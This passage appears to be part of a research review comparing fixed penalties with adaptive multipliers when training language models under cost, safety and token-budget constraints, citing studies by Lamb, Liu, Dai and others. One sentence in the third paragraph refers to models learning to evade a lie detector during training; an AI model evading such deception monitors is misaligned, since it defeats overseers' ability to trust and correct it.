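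A fixed penalty has no feedback loop, so the multiplier cannot oscillate. If the designer happens to set the penalty to the shadow price, the training objective is the same one that dual ascent searches for. Trying a few values may be enough. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that drift coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results and that the best value was around 0.01 to 0.02. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing Safe RLHF's moving multiplier with a fixed penalty. *BudgetThinker* (2025) trains models to keep to token budgets with a length reward and a staged curriculum.

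Lamb and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing eleven training objectives with budgets on tokens, tool calls and steps. Agents trained with a fixed reward of −1 for any overspending were generally the best at staying within their budgets unaided. Measured by success within the budget, a method that combined a learned price with a fixed penalty for the size of the overspend came closest on average to the best method at each budget. No method was best on every measure. All methods shared one random seed in each setting, so small differences may be noise. According to Lamb and colleagues, developers of some frontier models also use fixed penalties, such as DAPO's, which rises linearly with overspending, and Kimi K3's, which is a step function.

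Filtering harmful examples out of the training data avoids the loop and applies to every example instead of an average. In the experiments described earlier, training on fixed pairs of answers also gave models less opportunity to evade a lie detector. But a filter depends on the same imperfect judgements. If 53% of the answers are harmful and the filter misjudges 14% of the harmful answers and 14% of the harmless ones, about 16% of the answers it keeps are harmful.

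Supporters of explicit limits reply, as Ray and colleagues did for robots, that nobody can know the right penalty in advance. When Liu and colleagues cut the budget from 2,000 to 1,000 without retuning anything else, their adaptive method scored 47.1% using 1,643 tokens, while a fixed multiplier of 0.01 scored 45.6% using 2,897. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100 and found that none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as a multiplier adjusted during training. In the driving experiment, every model trained with fixed weights scored lower overall than the model it started from.

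These comparisons favour explicit limits, but none of them describes training with the weight fixed at the value the adaptive multiplier settled on. That test matters because well-chosen fixed multipliers were often competitive in Spoor and colleagues' robot experiments. If a fixed weight at the final value did as well, the adaptive multiplier's main benefit would be finding that value in one run. If it did worse, changing the multiplier during training would itself be helping, perhaps because a falling multiplier gives reward relatively more weight once the model is within the limit.

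Published evidence on stability is limited. The clearest documented failure is the collapse that Liu and colleagues found by plotting the whole run. None of these papers reports the summed positive violation, a measured response delay or a test with the multiplier frozen after training. CLAUSE offers a PID option but doesn't compare it with plain dual ascent. The papers also don't report violation rates for rare kinds of prompt or repeated runs on large models. The largest model in these experiments had nine billion parameters.
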